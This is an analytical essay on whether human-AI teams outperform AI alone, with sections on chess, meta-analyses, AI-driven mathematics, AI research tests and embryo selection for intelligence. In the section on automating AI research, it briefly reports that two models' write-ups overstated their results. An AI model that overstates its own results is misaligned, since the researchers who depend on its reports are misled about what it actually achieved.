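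The players had an average Elo rating of just over 1,800, and the engines averaged 3,155. Elo ratings use past results to predict future ones, and a 200-point lead implies an expected score of about 76 percent. The human and engine scales are only roughly comparable, but a gap this large implies that the human would score less than one point in a thousand games against an engine.

In conventional games, a rating 183 points higher (one standard deviation in this group) raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points and lowered the chance of losing by about 16. In centaur games this effect almost vanished. The engine's rating didn't predict results either, probably because anyone could get one of the best engines cheaply or for free. Draws rose from 39 percent of conventional games to 54 percent of centaur games and 77 percent of engine games, and serious mistakes became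 much rarer.

A player's earlier record with engines predicted results. A record one standard deviation better raised the chance of winning a centaur game by 7.6 percentage points and lowered the chance of losing an engine game by 8.4 points. In centaur chess, skill with engines was unrelated to ordinary chess skill. The researchers found background information on 12 of the 20 tournament winners, and ten of those 12 had studied computer science, data science or software engineering. Only six had an official chess rating, and their average was 1,994, a good club player's level.

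The evidence on engine tournaments comes from only 122 games. When the researchers also controlled for the engines' ratings, which they had for only 74 of those games, they could no longer detect the effect. Consistent results also don't show why a player does well. Krakowski and colleagues found that the number of different engines a player had used, a measure that doesn't depend on past results, predicted fewer losses in centaur games. But they didn't control for the power of each player's computer, and someone with a much faster machine would also do well year after year. Despite an extensive search, they found no account of exactly how people add value in engine tournaments.

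The study also can't show whether the best human partner was better than none, because the centaurs played against other centaurs.

### Correspondence chess runs out of wins

The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows its players to use engines and gives them an average of five days per move. If people can still improve on an engine's moves, correspondence chess gives them the most time to do it. The ICCF's recent world championship finals have 17 players, who each play 16 games.

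In the 1960s, long before engines were strong enough to help, Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses. The results in ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final* show that champions were winning far fewer games by the 2010s, and the decline has continued since.

| Final | Began | Champion's score out of 16 | Champion's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
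| 24th | 2009 | 11 | 6 |
| 29th | 2015 | 9.5 | 3 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 9 | 2 |
| 33rd | 2022 | 8.5 (ten players tied) | 1 each, because of an opponent's death |

Jon Edwards, an American, won the 32nd final on a tiebreak, 68.25 to 68, after tying with three others on 9 points. He wrote in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that he had needed "considerable fortune" and that one of his two wins came from a clerical error. According to *32nd iccf wc statistics*, a post on Chess.com, 119 of the 136 games were draws, and one player, Steffen Bock, lost 13 of the other 17. Without Bock's games, 116 of 120 were draws. Bock's losses may have had little to do with chess. Someone in a US Chess forum thread, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, checked a couple of them with Stockfish and found the final positions even.

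In the 33rd final, nobody won a game by outplaying an opponent. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, counted 126 draws and 10 wins, and every win resulted from the death of Aleksandr Dronov, a three-time champion, in December 2023. The ten players who received those wins shared the title, half a point ahead of the six who had already drawn with Dronov. In the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, ten days before Dronov died, Uski (2023) counted 55 draws and joked that 17 versions of Stockfish were playing. Another participant thought the only win might come from somebody miscopying an engine's move.

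### What a draw can hide

Chess is almost certainly a draw with perfect play, so once both sides avoid losing moves, a deeper understanding of the game may not affect the result. The finalists may therefore have differed in strength, and some may have added something to their engines, even if the results don't show it. Any test on which the AI is close to a perfect score has the same problem.

A player's expected score is the chance of winning plus half the chance of a draw. If a share d of games are draws, the most that a player can score, by winning all the others, is:

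S = 1 − d/2

If a team never lost to an engine and 39 percent of their games were drawn, as in the conventional games that Krakowski and colleagues studied, the team would average 0.805 points per game, which corresponds to a lead of about 246 Elo points. With 98 percent draws, it would average 0.51 points, a lead of about 7 Elo points, and would look almost exactly equal to the engine. A small advantage might not appear at all. If each game had a 1 percent chance of a decisive result, 126 games would all end in draws about 28 percent of the time.

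Organizers of engine tournaments reduce draws by starting games from openings that favor one side and having each engine play both sides. A commenter in Uski's thread *ICCF tries to value draws* reported that the ICCF was trying such openings in a tournament for highly rated players. Twenty years after beating Hydra, Nickel wrote in ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* (2025) that draws in correspondence chess were approaching 100 percent, and described a plan to test a different scoring system. The ICCF's rules committee also considered a separate rated division without engines, but most members did not support it, according to the ICCF's *Report of the Rules Director*.

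Direct tests of teams against unaided engines are rare. The most informative recent one is probably a 2017 online freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, in which an engine called Zor finished first and the best centaur came third. It was only one event, and it doesn't isolate the human's effect, because entrants could use different engines and hardware. Nobody appears to have published a match between a strong team and a current engine with equal computing power and time. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, Edwards (2023) dismissed the idea that anyone running Stockfish on a laptop could draw with top correspondence players, and challenged people who believed it to prove it. Even if the believers are right about the draws, the top players could still be slightly stronger, so a useful test would need openings that produce wins.

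### Redundant, or working elsewhere?

One reading of this history is that humans became redundant. Another is that their contribution moved from choosing moves to choosing and directing engines.

Edwards gives the best case for the second reading, a clear example of a person knowing where an engine's evaluation was wrong. In a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion, he played a bishop move that engines had long rejected because it appeared to lose a piece. The move worked because of a bishop sacrifice four moves later, a type of sacrifice Edwards had written a book about. Engines rated the line as winning only when he made them analyze the position after the sacrifice. The former world champion Viswanathan Anand later reached the same position and played a different move.

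However, that game was played before Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020. Edwards writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that everything changed with the new engines, and that the main remaining hope for humans may be slow maneuvering in positions with fixed pawns. His best recent example of human direction is his attempt at this against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final. He believed he had a winning plan, but it required more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He tried another plan and drew.

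Some of what looks like skill may also be due to better hardware. Edwards owned two servers that could evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second. He thought Russia did poorly in the correspondence Olympiad mainly because sanctions kept its players from obtaining powerful computers, and that this partly explained his win over Lobanov.

Ciancarini and Pareschi describe a "dynamic complementarity boundary" between tasks on which a team outperforms its stronger partner and tasks on which that partner does just as well alone. The boundary moves as the partners' abilities, their division of work and their authority over decisions change. A person who can no longer improve on an engine's moves may still be useful for selecting tools or handling exceptions.

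The idea that people move to a new task when they stop being useful at an old one fits the history of chess well, but it would fit almost any history, because one can always suppose that there is a new task. It can be tested only if someone names the task and compares the team with the engine alone. In chess, the obvious candidate is selecting and tuning engines. The evidence that this mattered ends in 2017 and comes from games between teams, not from games between a team and an engine alone.

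Even if people still configure engines better than machines do, this is less encouraging for intelligence amplification than it first appears. Someone who configures an engine and then leaves it alone has helped to build a strong player, but the AI does all the thinking during the game. Directing an engine during the game, as Edwards did, is real teamwork, but recent evidence that people help is weakest there. Treating the two activities as one surviving human role would therefore be misleading.

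Engines can also amplify people by teaching them. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment by Schut and colleagues (2025), who extracted ideas from AlphaZero, a neural-network chess system, that were missing from human games. Four elite grandmasters studied positions illustrating these ideas and then did better on other positions of this kind. This gain remains when the computer is off, although the grandmasters are still far weaker than the engine.

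Chess also leaves little room for some things people contribute in other fields. The rules fix the goal, and the board contains all the information a player needs. Krakowski and colleagues contrast chess with the fragrance industry, where some perfumers still work with data scientists because machines can't smell a fragrance and predict the emotions it will trigger.

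## Human-AI teams in professional and scientific work

Few jobs have rules as clear as those of chess. Doctors, investors and programmers often have vague goals and have to gather information from many places, so they may still add something to an AI's work. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on teams of humans and AI. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone have combined results from these experiments in two meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies.

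*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, used 370 comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Few of those experiments used generative AI, which produces text, code or images. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a second meta-analysis by the same researchers, covered 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new, and found the same pattern.

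### How large the effects are

The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, speed and creative quality. To put them on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is roughly:

g = (team's average − comparison average) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is the typical spread of scores around their average. g also includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. If people working alone average 50 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.53 means people with AI average about 55.

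| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the experiments | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Augmentation gain (g) | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Comparisons used for the gain | 370 | 1,955 |
| Synergy (g) | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Comparisons used for synergy | 370 | 171 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the 2026 figures mean that a randomly chosen team beats a randomly chosen person about 65 percent of the time, but beats the better of the two parties only about 40 percent of the time.

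Synergy may not have worsened since 2024. The 95 percent confidence interval for the new figure, −0.52 to −0.18, includes the old figure. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight experiments with unusual results, the new figure shrank to −0.20.

The gain and the synergy in the 2026 column also come from mostly different experiments. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, so the rest couldn't show whether there was synergy. Those 54 may not be typical, since researchers may be more likely to test an AI alone on tasks where they expect it to do well.

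The method also makes synergy look slightly worse than it is. The researchers compared each team with the better of the two solo scores in the same experiment, and the higher of two scores is partly luck. If the person and the AI are equally good and each solo average comes from 50 attempts, the higher average will be about 0.08 standard deviations too high. This bias could explain at most a modest part of the −0.35, and it is smaller when either the person or the AI is clearly stronger.

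The results also varied greatly. The researchers estimated that real differences between the experiments, rather than chance, caused about 93 percent of the variation in the gain and 94 percent in synergy. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular job. A rough calculation from the confidence interval suggests that synergy typically differed from the average by about 0.6. If so, a quarter or more of the experiments had positive synergy.

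### Which teams did better

People gained more from AI when it was better at the task than they were. This is almost inevitable, because someone can improve just by accepting a stronger AI's answers. The AI's lead was mostly in decision-making tasks. In creative tasks, people and AI performed about equally well.

In *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, Tong (2026) reviewed earlier research and concluded that synergy tends to be negative when teams make judgments and decisions but positive when they create content and formulate problems. The new meta-analysis supports this only indirectly. Evenly matched partners have more room for synergy, but Vaccaro and colleagues do not report that creative teams achieved synergy.

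Both the gain and the synergy were also higher in experiments where teams divided the work, for example by giving the person and the AI different sub-tasks. This is encouraging for the kind of collaboration that Licklider and Engelbart had in mind.

However, the evidence for higher synergy in experiments that divide the work is weak. The p-value was 0.031, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about 3 percent of the time if dividing the work had no effect. The researchers tested many features of the experiments and did not correct for the number of tests. With ten independent tests, the chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck is about 40 percent. Experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways, such as using tasks that are easier to split.

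### A review by AI agents

AI agents did most of the work on the second meta-analysis. The three researchers set the rules in advance. OpenAI models then screened 15,495 records, judged 2,403 worth reading, chose the 420 papers and extracted the numbers. The system repeats the process as new papers appear.

Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability. A model from Anthropic, a rival company, also checked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90 percent of the decisions about which papers to read and 83 percent of those about which to include, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. With no errors found in 30 papers, the error rate across all the papers could still be as high as about 10 percent. Models from different companies may also make the same mistakes.

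Some limits would apply to a human review too. The agents included only peer-reviewed papers in English, and peer review takes time, so many of the experiments probably used models that are now well out of date. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, so the true average gain may be somewhat below 0.53. The researchers found no clear sign of this problem in the synergy results.

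### Picking successful ventures

Predicting which new businesses will succeed seems like a good task for a human-AI team, because an experienced investor might notice things that a model misses. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested this on 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website. Nobody knew yet how much each project would raise, so the models could not have learned the answers in training.

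The models compared each pair of the 30 projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers recruited online split the same comparisons between them. Three investors with business-school training ranked all the projects on paper, while being filmed and without using any technology.

The researchers scored each ranking by its correlation with the final one, where 1 is a perfect match and guessing averages 0. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. The three investors scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and the managers' combined ranking scored 0.19. Combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's produced a score of 0.67, better than the investor alone but worse than the model alone.

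Averaging two rankings can produce something better than either, but only if they differ enough. If H and A are the person's and the AI's scores, and q is the correlation between their rankings, an equal-weight average scores approximately:

T = (H + A) / √(2(1 + q))

With scores of 0.45 and 0.74, the average beats the model only if q is below about 0.29. A result of 0.67 implies that q was about 0.58, the top of the range that Csaszar and colleagues report between the investors and the leading models. With q that high, even ideal weights would give a combined score of only about 0.74. The investor's ranking therefore seems to have added almost no useful information to Gemini's.

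One reason may be that everyone read the same project summaries. Investors can normally meet the founders or try the product, but the experiment didn't allow this. The investors also never saw the model's ranking, so the experiment didn't test how well they could have done by working with the model.

The experiment was also small, with only 30 projects, so the difference between Gemini and the best investor could plausibly be chance (p = 0.063). The researchers identified the best of about 20 models only after seeing the results, so its score probably includes some luck. The models scored somewhat lower on a second set of 26 projects, which only they ranked, but the leading models remained among the strongest.

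The choice of measure matters here too. The managers ranked the whole list badly, but their five favorite projects raised 85 percent as much as the actual top five, compared with 50 percent for the best investor's five. Someone with money for five projects would have done better to follow the managers, even though the investor had the higher correlation.

### Mathematics with more and less human help

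In 2026, mathematicians' part in AI-assisted research has ranged from long conversations to a single prompt. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) described some people who found new proof strategies through extensive chats with models, and some programs that formulated a conjecture, proved it and checked the proof with very little human intervention.

Google DeepMind (2026) had reported a similar range in February for its research agent, Aletheia. Aletheia produced one paper, on numbers called eigenweights, without human intervention. Another paper, on systems of interacting particles, was a collaboration between people and the AI.

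In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 open problems with very little human help. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, adds that a single agent produced most of the results.

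*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved, which is about 6 percent of all the problems it tried. Each result took as much computing as about three hours of an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs, and 14 others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics.

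By the test suggested earlier, this is pure AI. People chose the questions, and mathematicians' earlier work had made them meaningful, but the model did the thinking that led from each question to its answer.

### Carlo Pagano and the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

Google DeepMind's result in December involved a mathematician much more closely. It concerns how whole numbers break down into primes. Every whole number breaks down in only one way, but this uniqueness can fail in larger number systems called quadratic fields, and an object called the class group measures how badly it fails. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the statistics of these groups. One prediction is that, for each odd prime, a certain part of the group has an average size of exactly 2 across the imaginary quadratic fields. Mathematicians had proved the case for 3 in 1971 but then made little progress on 5.

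Cogentic, a system that coordinates many AI agents, proved the case of 5 using an internal version of Gemini 4. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) attributes the first discovery and the later advances to the system, guided by the number theorist Carlo Pagano. This could mean that Pagano supplied the ideas and the agents worked out the details, as in Licklider's division of labor.

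*谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives the order of events that Pagano and the other researchers recorded, which is almost the reverse. Cogentic first improved a bound that had stood for 26 years, then proved that the average size was finite. The researchers urged it to look for the exact value, which it eventually found. Pagano understood enough of the proof to see its main idea only after that.

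Pagano turned that idea into a general method for all odd primes and gave it back to the agents. Cogentic used the method to find a new proof of the 1971 theorem and to show that the class number (the size of the class group) is divisible by 3 for a fixed share of quadratic fields. Aletheia 2, the successor to the agent from February, used the same method to improve a bound for the prime 7.

Pagano therefore seems to have contributed most after the first proof, by recognizing what was general in it. That contribution makes Pagano part of the system that produced the later results. For the original theorem, the human contribution was mainly choosing the problem and encouraging the agents to continue.

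### Why these results don't measure synergy

Neither OpenAI's release nor the Cohen–Lenstra work compared a team with the same AI working alone. OpenAI had no team. It also published very little about its procedure, as Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, and only ten of the proofs came with their prompts. DeepMind had a team, but nobody ran the same agents on the same problem without Pagano. The agents might have found the general method themselves with more time, or they might have stopped after proving that the average was finite.

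Cogentic can sometimes work without a mathematician's guidance. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*, reports six other papers, from November, that involved no human help beyond the first prompt. They addressed different problems, which may have been easier or better suited to the agents, so comparing them with the Cohen–Lenstra papers wouldn't show how much Pagano added.

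A proper test would randomly assign open problems either to agents alone or to the same agents working with a specialist, with the same computing budget for both groups. It would have to be quite large. If the agents alone made progress on 9 percent of problems, as OpenAI's model did, and adding a specialist doubled that rate, a test with 200 problems in each group would have about a three in four chance of detecting the difference. Paying specialists to work on 200 problems seems affordable for a company that can attempt 4,000.

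Human-AI teams have more room for synergy here than in chess. OpenAI's model made no reported progress on about 90 percent of its problems, so a team that solved even a small share of those would beat it. But people may not be able to help with them, since earlier human efforts had failed on most.

VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the first strategies and interpret the results. The evidence supports the claim about strategies less well than the other two, because a model working from a single prompt usually has to find its own strategy.

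In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) makes a good case that understanding the results matters. He argues that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers, they could use them for many other things, some of them practical. Pagano did something similar with a single proof. Aaronson adds that people could also leave this to AI models if they were happy to, so it isn't necessarily a lasting human role.

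### Where AI alone still falls short

AI has done less well at inventing methods for AI research. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about AI's ability to invent.

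The AI company Prime Intellect had several models do AI research without internet access, and none found a fundamentally new method. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how well they interpreted noisy results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers were not yet public. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A second model with different supporting software failed in similar ways.

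The Cohen–Lenstra proof suggests that machines can supply originality as well as effort. Cogentic replaced one intractable equation with two simpler linked ones, then controlled the errors with tools from a distant branch of mathematics. Anyone would call this original if a person had done it.

A better explanation may be that results are harder to check in AI research than in mathematics. A system can test each step of a proof, discard the failures and build on what remains. An experiment in AI training gives noisy results, costs money to repeat and can look successful for the wrong reasons. In such work, people may contribute most by deciding which experiments are worth running and by questioning promising results. This is only a hypothesis, because the tests in the two fields differed in many other ways, including which models they used.

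*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) gives a longer list of human strengths, including practical knowledge of experiments, social intelligence and the ability to tell important questions from merely tractable ones. King has built robot scientists since the early 2000s and expects AI to automate science, so the list isn't a defence of human jobs. But it rests on King's judgment rather than measurement, and some of these human advantages may not last.

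Anthropic stated in June that humans were responsible for only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions in some AI research, according to the technology site The Decoder. The human contribution could still be large, because some decisions matter much more than others. If a project involves a hundred choices and one of them is whether to abandon the whole approach, that choice may matter more than the other 99 together.

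None of these tests measured teams either. In Epoch AI's test, the humans were the stronger party, so synergy would mean researchers with a model did better than researchers without one. A model that achieves 15 percent of the improvement on its own might still save researchers months of work, or it might waste their time with overstated results.

### More code than software

Even when AI speeds up a person's work, much of the gain can fail to reach other people. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

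One possible explanation is Amdahl's law, under which the time taken by the rest of a job limits the gain from speeding up one part. If coding had taken about 36 percent of the total time, making it 2.8 times as fast and changing nothing else would raise releases by 30 percent. The rest of the time might go to deciding what to build, testing it and reviewing other people's code. On these assumptions, even instant coding would raise releases by only about 56 percent.

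This calculation is only illustrative, because 180 percent was the largest increase in coding activity, and activity isn't the same as speed. Programmers may also have written more code than each release needed, or used the AI for small projects they never meant to publish. The weak response of downloads suggests that limited demand for new software is another constraint.

The figures do not measure synergy, because they compare programmers who use AI with programmers who don't. But they show why an experiment on one step of a job can overestimate the effect of amplification on the whole job. Releases could rise much further if agents also took over testing and review, though people would then do less of the work.

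### Would practiced experts do better?

Defenders of human-AI teams often reply that most experiments test these teams unfairly. The participants may be novices who have never used the system, the tasks may take only minutes, and the interface may do little more than display the AI's answer. Experts who had worked with a good system for months might achieve the synergy that these experiments failed to find.

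Some of the evidence supports this. Vaccaro and colleagues found that online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, and that teams did better when they divided the work, which a well-designed system could encourage. In freestyle chess, players with a good record of using engines won more games, and ordinary chess skill hardly mattered. This suggests practice with the machine can be more useful than expertise in the subject.

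However, the result for crowdworkers measures their gain over working alone, not synergy. Besides having less expertise than professionals, crowdworkers often earn little and have good reason to finish quickly. Paying more attention to the AI would raise their gain, but would only bring them closer to the AI's own score unless they also learned to recognize its mistakes.

Experiments with experts have had mixed results. Clinicians achieved no synergy with the AI in four of the seven medical studies described earlier. In the venture tournament, the weakest of the three investors did hardly better than chance, and even the best one's ranking added almost nothing to the model's. But these experts had little or no practice with the particular AI, so the results address the complaint about novices better than the one about practice.

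Pagano is closer to the kind of person the reply describes. Pagano is a specialist in the right field and had experience with such systems as one of the mathematicians who worked on *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Google DeepMind paper. The partnership had some of the best agents available and a problem that deserved a long effort. It produced more than the first proof, which is consistent with the reply, but without a run of the agents alone there is no way to tell how much of the extra was due to Pagano.

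Practice can also make the team worse. Tong lists a gradual loss of human skill among the reasons teams fail, and someone who lets an AI do most of the work for a year may become worse at noticing its errors. The AI also changes during that year, so a programmer who has learned where one model tends to go wrong may have to start again with its successor, whose mistakes will probably be rarer and harder to spot.

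Correspondence chess players won fewer games as engines improved, even though they had years of experience, days for each move and powerful computers. People can contribute more to professional and scientific work than to chess, so a similar decline may not happen there, or may happen later. To find out, researchers would need to follow experienced teams for months and, each time a new model came out, give the AI alone the same problems and computing budget.

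## Raising human intelligence by biological means

Many human-AI teams do worse than their AI would alone because the humans can't keep up with it. One possible response is to make the humans smarter. The biological ways of doing this range from better food to rebuilt genomes, and their likely gains also vary widely. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who advocates such work, calls a method weak if it adds less than one standard deviation of intelligence (15 IQ points) and strong if it adds more than two and a half (about 38 points).

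### Weak methods

The weak methods with the clearest benefits mostly repair damage. In the *SRG 4* discussion, one participant put the average gain from treating iodine deficiency at 3 to 4 IQ points. Another estimated that falling lead exposure added perhaps 5 points between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, after which too little lead remained for further cuts to matter much. These gains are large for a whole population, but people who already have enough iodine and hardly any lead in their blood get no benefit.

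Drugs and training have less to offer. Caffeine makes people more alert, but alertness isn't the ability to understand harder ideas, and stimulants make thinking worse beyond some dose. Practicing a test raises scores on that test. Schooling raises IQ scores too, though it's unclear how general or lasting the gains are. Combining weak methods also tends to produce less than the sum of their separate effects, because two drugs that act on the same system soon reach its limit.

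A weak method can still matter if enough people use it, because a small rise in average IQ greatly increases the number of people with very high IQs. Benson-Tilsen calculates that raising the IQ of a random tenth of the population by half a standard deviation would multiply the number of people with an IQ of 160 or more by about 1.6. Raising the IQ of one person in a hundred by three standard deviations would multiply that number by about 50.

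Benson-Tilsen also argues that weak methods aren't much easier to develop than strong ones, because the hard part is finding out what raises general intelligence at all, and anyone who knows that can usually make the method stronger. This seems right for genetics, where the information used to choose a slightly better embryo could also guide much larger changes. It's less convincing for drugs, because a drug could have a small effect and no stronger version.

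### Benson-Tilsen's taxonomy of strong methods

Benson-Tilsen's target is intelligence seven standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. The taxonomy covers every way of reaching it that keeps a human brain, or a copy of one, at the center.

| Method | What it would do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Germline engineering | Give a child a genome with many favorable variants | Making a cell with that genome that develops normally |
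| Gene editing in adult brains | Change variants in living brain cells | Reaching enough cells, after the brain has already developed |
| Signaling molecules | Switch on useful brain states, such as a child's ability to learn | Nobody knows which molecules would work, or what harm they would do |
| Neuron transplants | Add more than 100 million neurons | Getting the new neurons to connect usefully |
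| Electrical links within or between brains | Add fast connections between areas of brain tissue | Too few connections, and electrodes that kill neurons |
| Brain emulation | Run a brain as software, then improve it | Slow processes inside neurons are poorly understood |
| Support for thinking | Improve tools, mental habits and institutions | Gains are probably small |

Benson-Tilsen also rates the methods in a summary table but labels the numbers as made up, so they are only one advocate's guesses. In the taxonomy, Benson-Tilsen is most confident about germline engineering, which changes the genome a child starts life with, and calls it "the way that will work".

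The reasoning behind that opinion starts from an objection to all enhancement, known as Algernon's law. If a simple change to the brain made people more intelligent without a drawback, evolution would probably have made it already. Anyone who claims that a drug or implant improves a healthy brain therefore needs to explain why evolution hasn't already produced the same improvement. For example, the change might use more energy, which mattered when food was scarce but doesn't now. Genetic methods need less of an explanation, because they copy differences that already exist between people. Researchers can see which variants are more common in people who score well on intelligence tests without understanding how the brain works.

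### How embryo selection works

Embryo selection, an addition to in vitro fertilization (IVF), is the only one of these genetic methods on sale. A clinic collects eggs, fertilizes them and lets the embryos grow for a few days. It then takes a few cells from each embryo, and a laboratory reads their DNA. Software turns the result into a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the estimated small effects of many genetic variants. The parents use the embryo with the highest score first.

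The estimated effects come from genome-wide association studies, which test variants across the genome in hundreds of thousands of people to see which ones go with higher or lower values of the trait. How much the parents can expect to gain depends on the number of embryos, how much the embryos differ and how well the score ranks them:

Expected gain = i(n) × 7.5 IQ points × accuracy

Here n is the number of embryos, and i(n) is the average value of the highest of n random draws from a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Accuracy is the correlation between the embryos' scores and their true genetic values for IQ, ranging from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one.

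The 7.5 is the standard deviation of those genetic values among siblings. The variance of IQ in the population is 15², or 225. If heritability is one half, genetic differences account for 112.5 of this. About half of the genetic variance is between families and half is among siblings, because each child receives a random half of each parent's DNA. The genetic variance among siblings is therefore about 56.25, and its square root is 7.5.

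With ten embryos, i(n) is 1.54, so a perfect score would give a gain of 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. With an accuracy of 0.4, the gain is about 4.6 points.

| Embryos | i(n) | Gain with a perfect score | Gain with accuracy 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 9.7 |

The gain from embryo selection is measured against an embryo picked at random from the same couple. Extra embryos soon add little, and going from 10 to 1,000 only about doubles the gain. The gain rises in direct proportion to the accuracy of the genetic score used to rank the embryos.

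### The early estimates

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made the calculation well known in 2014. According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they simulated 10 million couples, assumed the same spread of 7.5 points and found the same gain of 11.5 points from ten embryos. This was an upper limit, since no score was close to perfect. In their abstract, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reproduced in *New Paper*, they predicted that embryo selection alone would have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years.

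Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated the IQ gain parents could have expected from embryo selection at the time. They simulated embryos from the genomes of real people and used a genetic score that explained about 4 percent of the variation in IQ, equivalent to an accuracy of about 0.3 in the formula above. Selecting the highest-scoring of ten embryos gave an average gain of about 3 points. Selecting from five, the typical number from one IVF cycle, gave about 2.5.

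Individual results would also vary widely around the average. Karavani and colleagues considered average parents who use a much better score, one that explains 15 percent of the variation, to choose among ten embryos. Their child would have an expected IQ of about 106, but the 95 percent range would run from 88 to 125, and about one such child in four would be below 100. They also checked scores for height in 28 large families whose children had grown up. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only a quarter of the families, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*.

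Embryo selection loses part of its potential gain during IVF, because the best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on 2016 technology, also put the ideal gain from ten embryos at about 3 IQ points. After accounting for such losses in two real groups of patients, it estimated gains of only 0.39 and 0.68 points.

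### How good the scores are now

A genetic score can predict IQ well among unrelated people and still be poor at choosing between a couple's embryos. Some of its accuracy may come from factors such as wealth or ancestry, which vary between families but are shared by siblings. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* therefore stresses that companies need to test their scores on siblings.

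Two recent tests of this kind gave very different results. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* used a publicly available type of score and followed British twins to age 25. Among unrelated adults, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with intelligence 0.30 standard deviations higher. Between non-identical twins, the figure was only 0.15.

The other test was of a commercial score. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) gives a figure of about 0.45 between siblings, after correcting for the unreliability of short intelligence tests. Before the correction, it was about 0.36 in the larger of the two samples.

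Siblings' scores vary about 0.71 times as much as those of unrelated people. With the commercial figure, one standard deviation among embryos therefore corresponds to 0.45 × 0.71 × 15, or about 4.8 IQ points. Choosing the best of ten embryos gives about 7.3 points, and the best of five about 5.6. With the twin study's figure, the best of ten gives about 2.5.

The correction for unreliable tests explains only a small part of the gap. The commercial score is also newer and combines more data, and the two studies tested different people in different ways. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the gap is due to the score, because the company has kept its exact method secret. One of the journal's three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper for that reason. The company showed, though, that its general conclusions also hold for a score built from public data.

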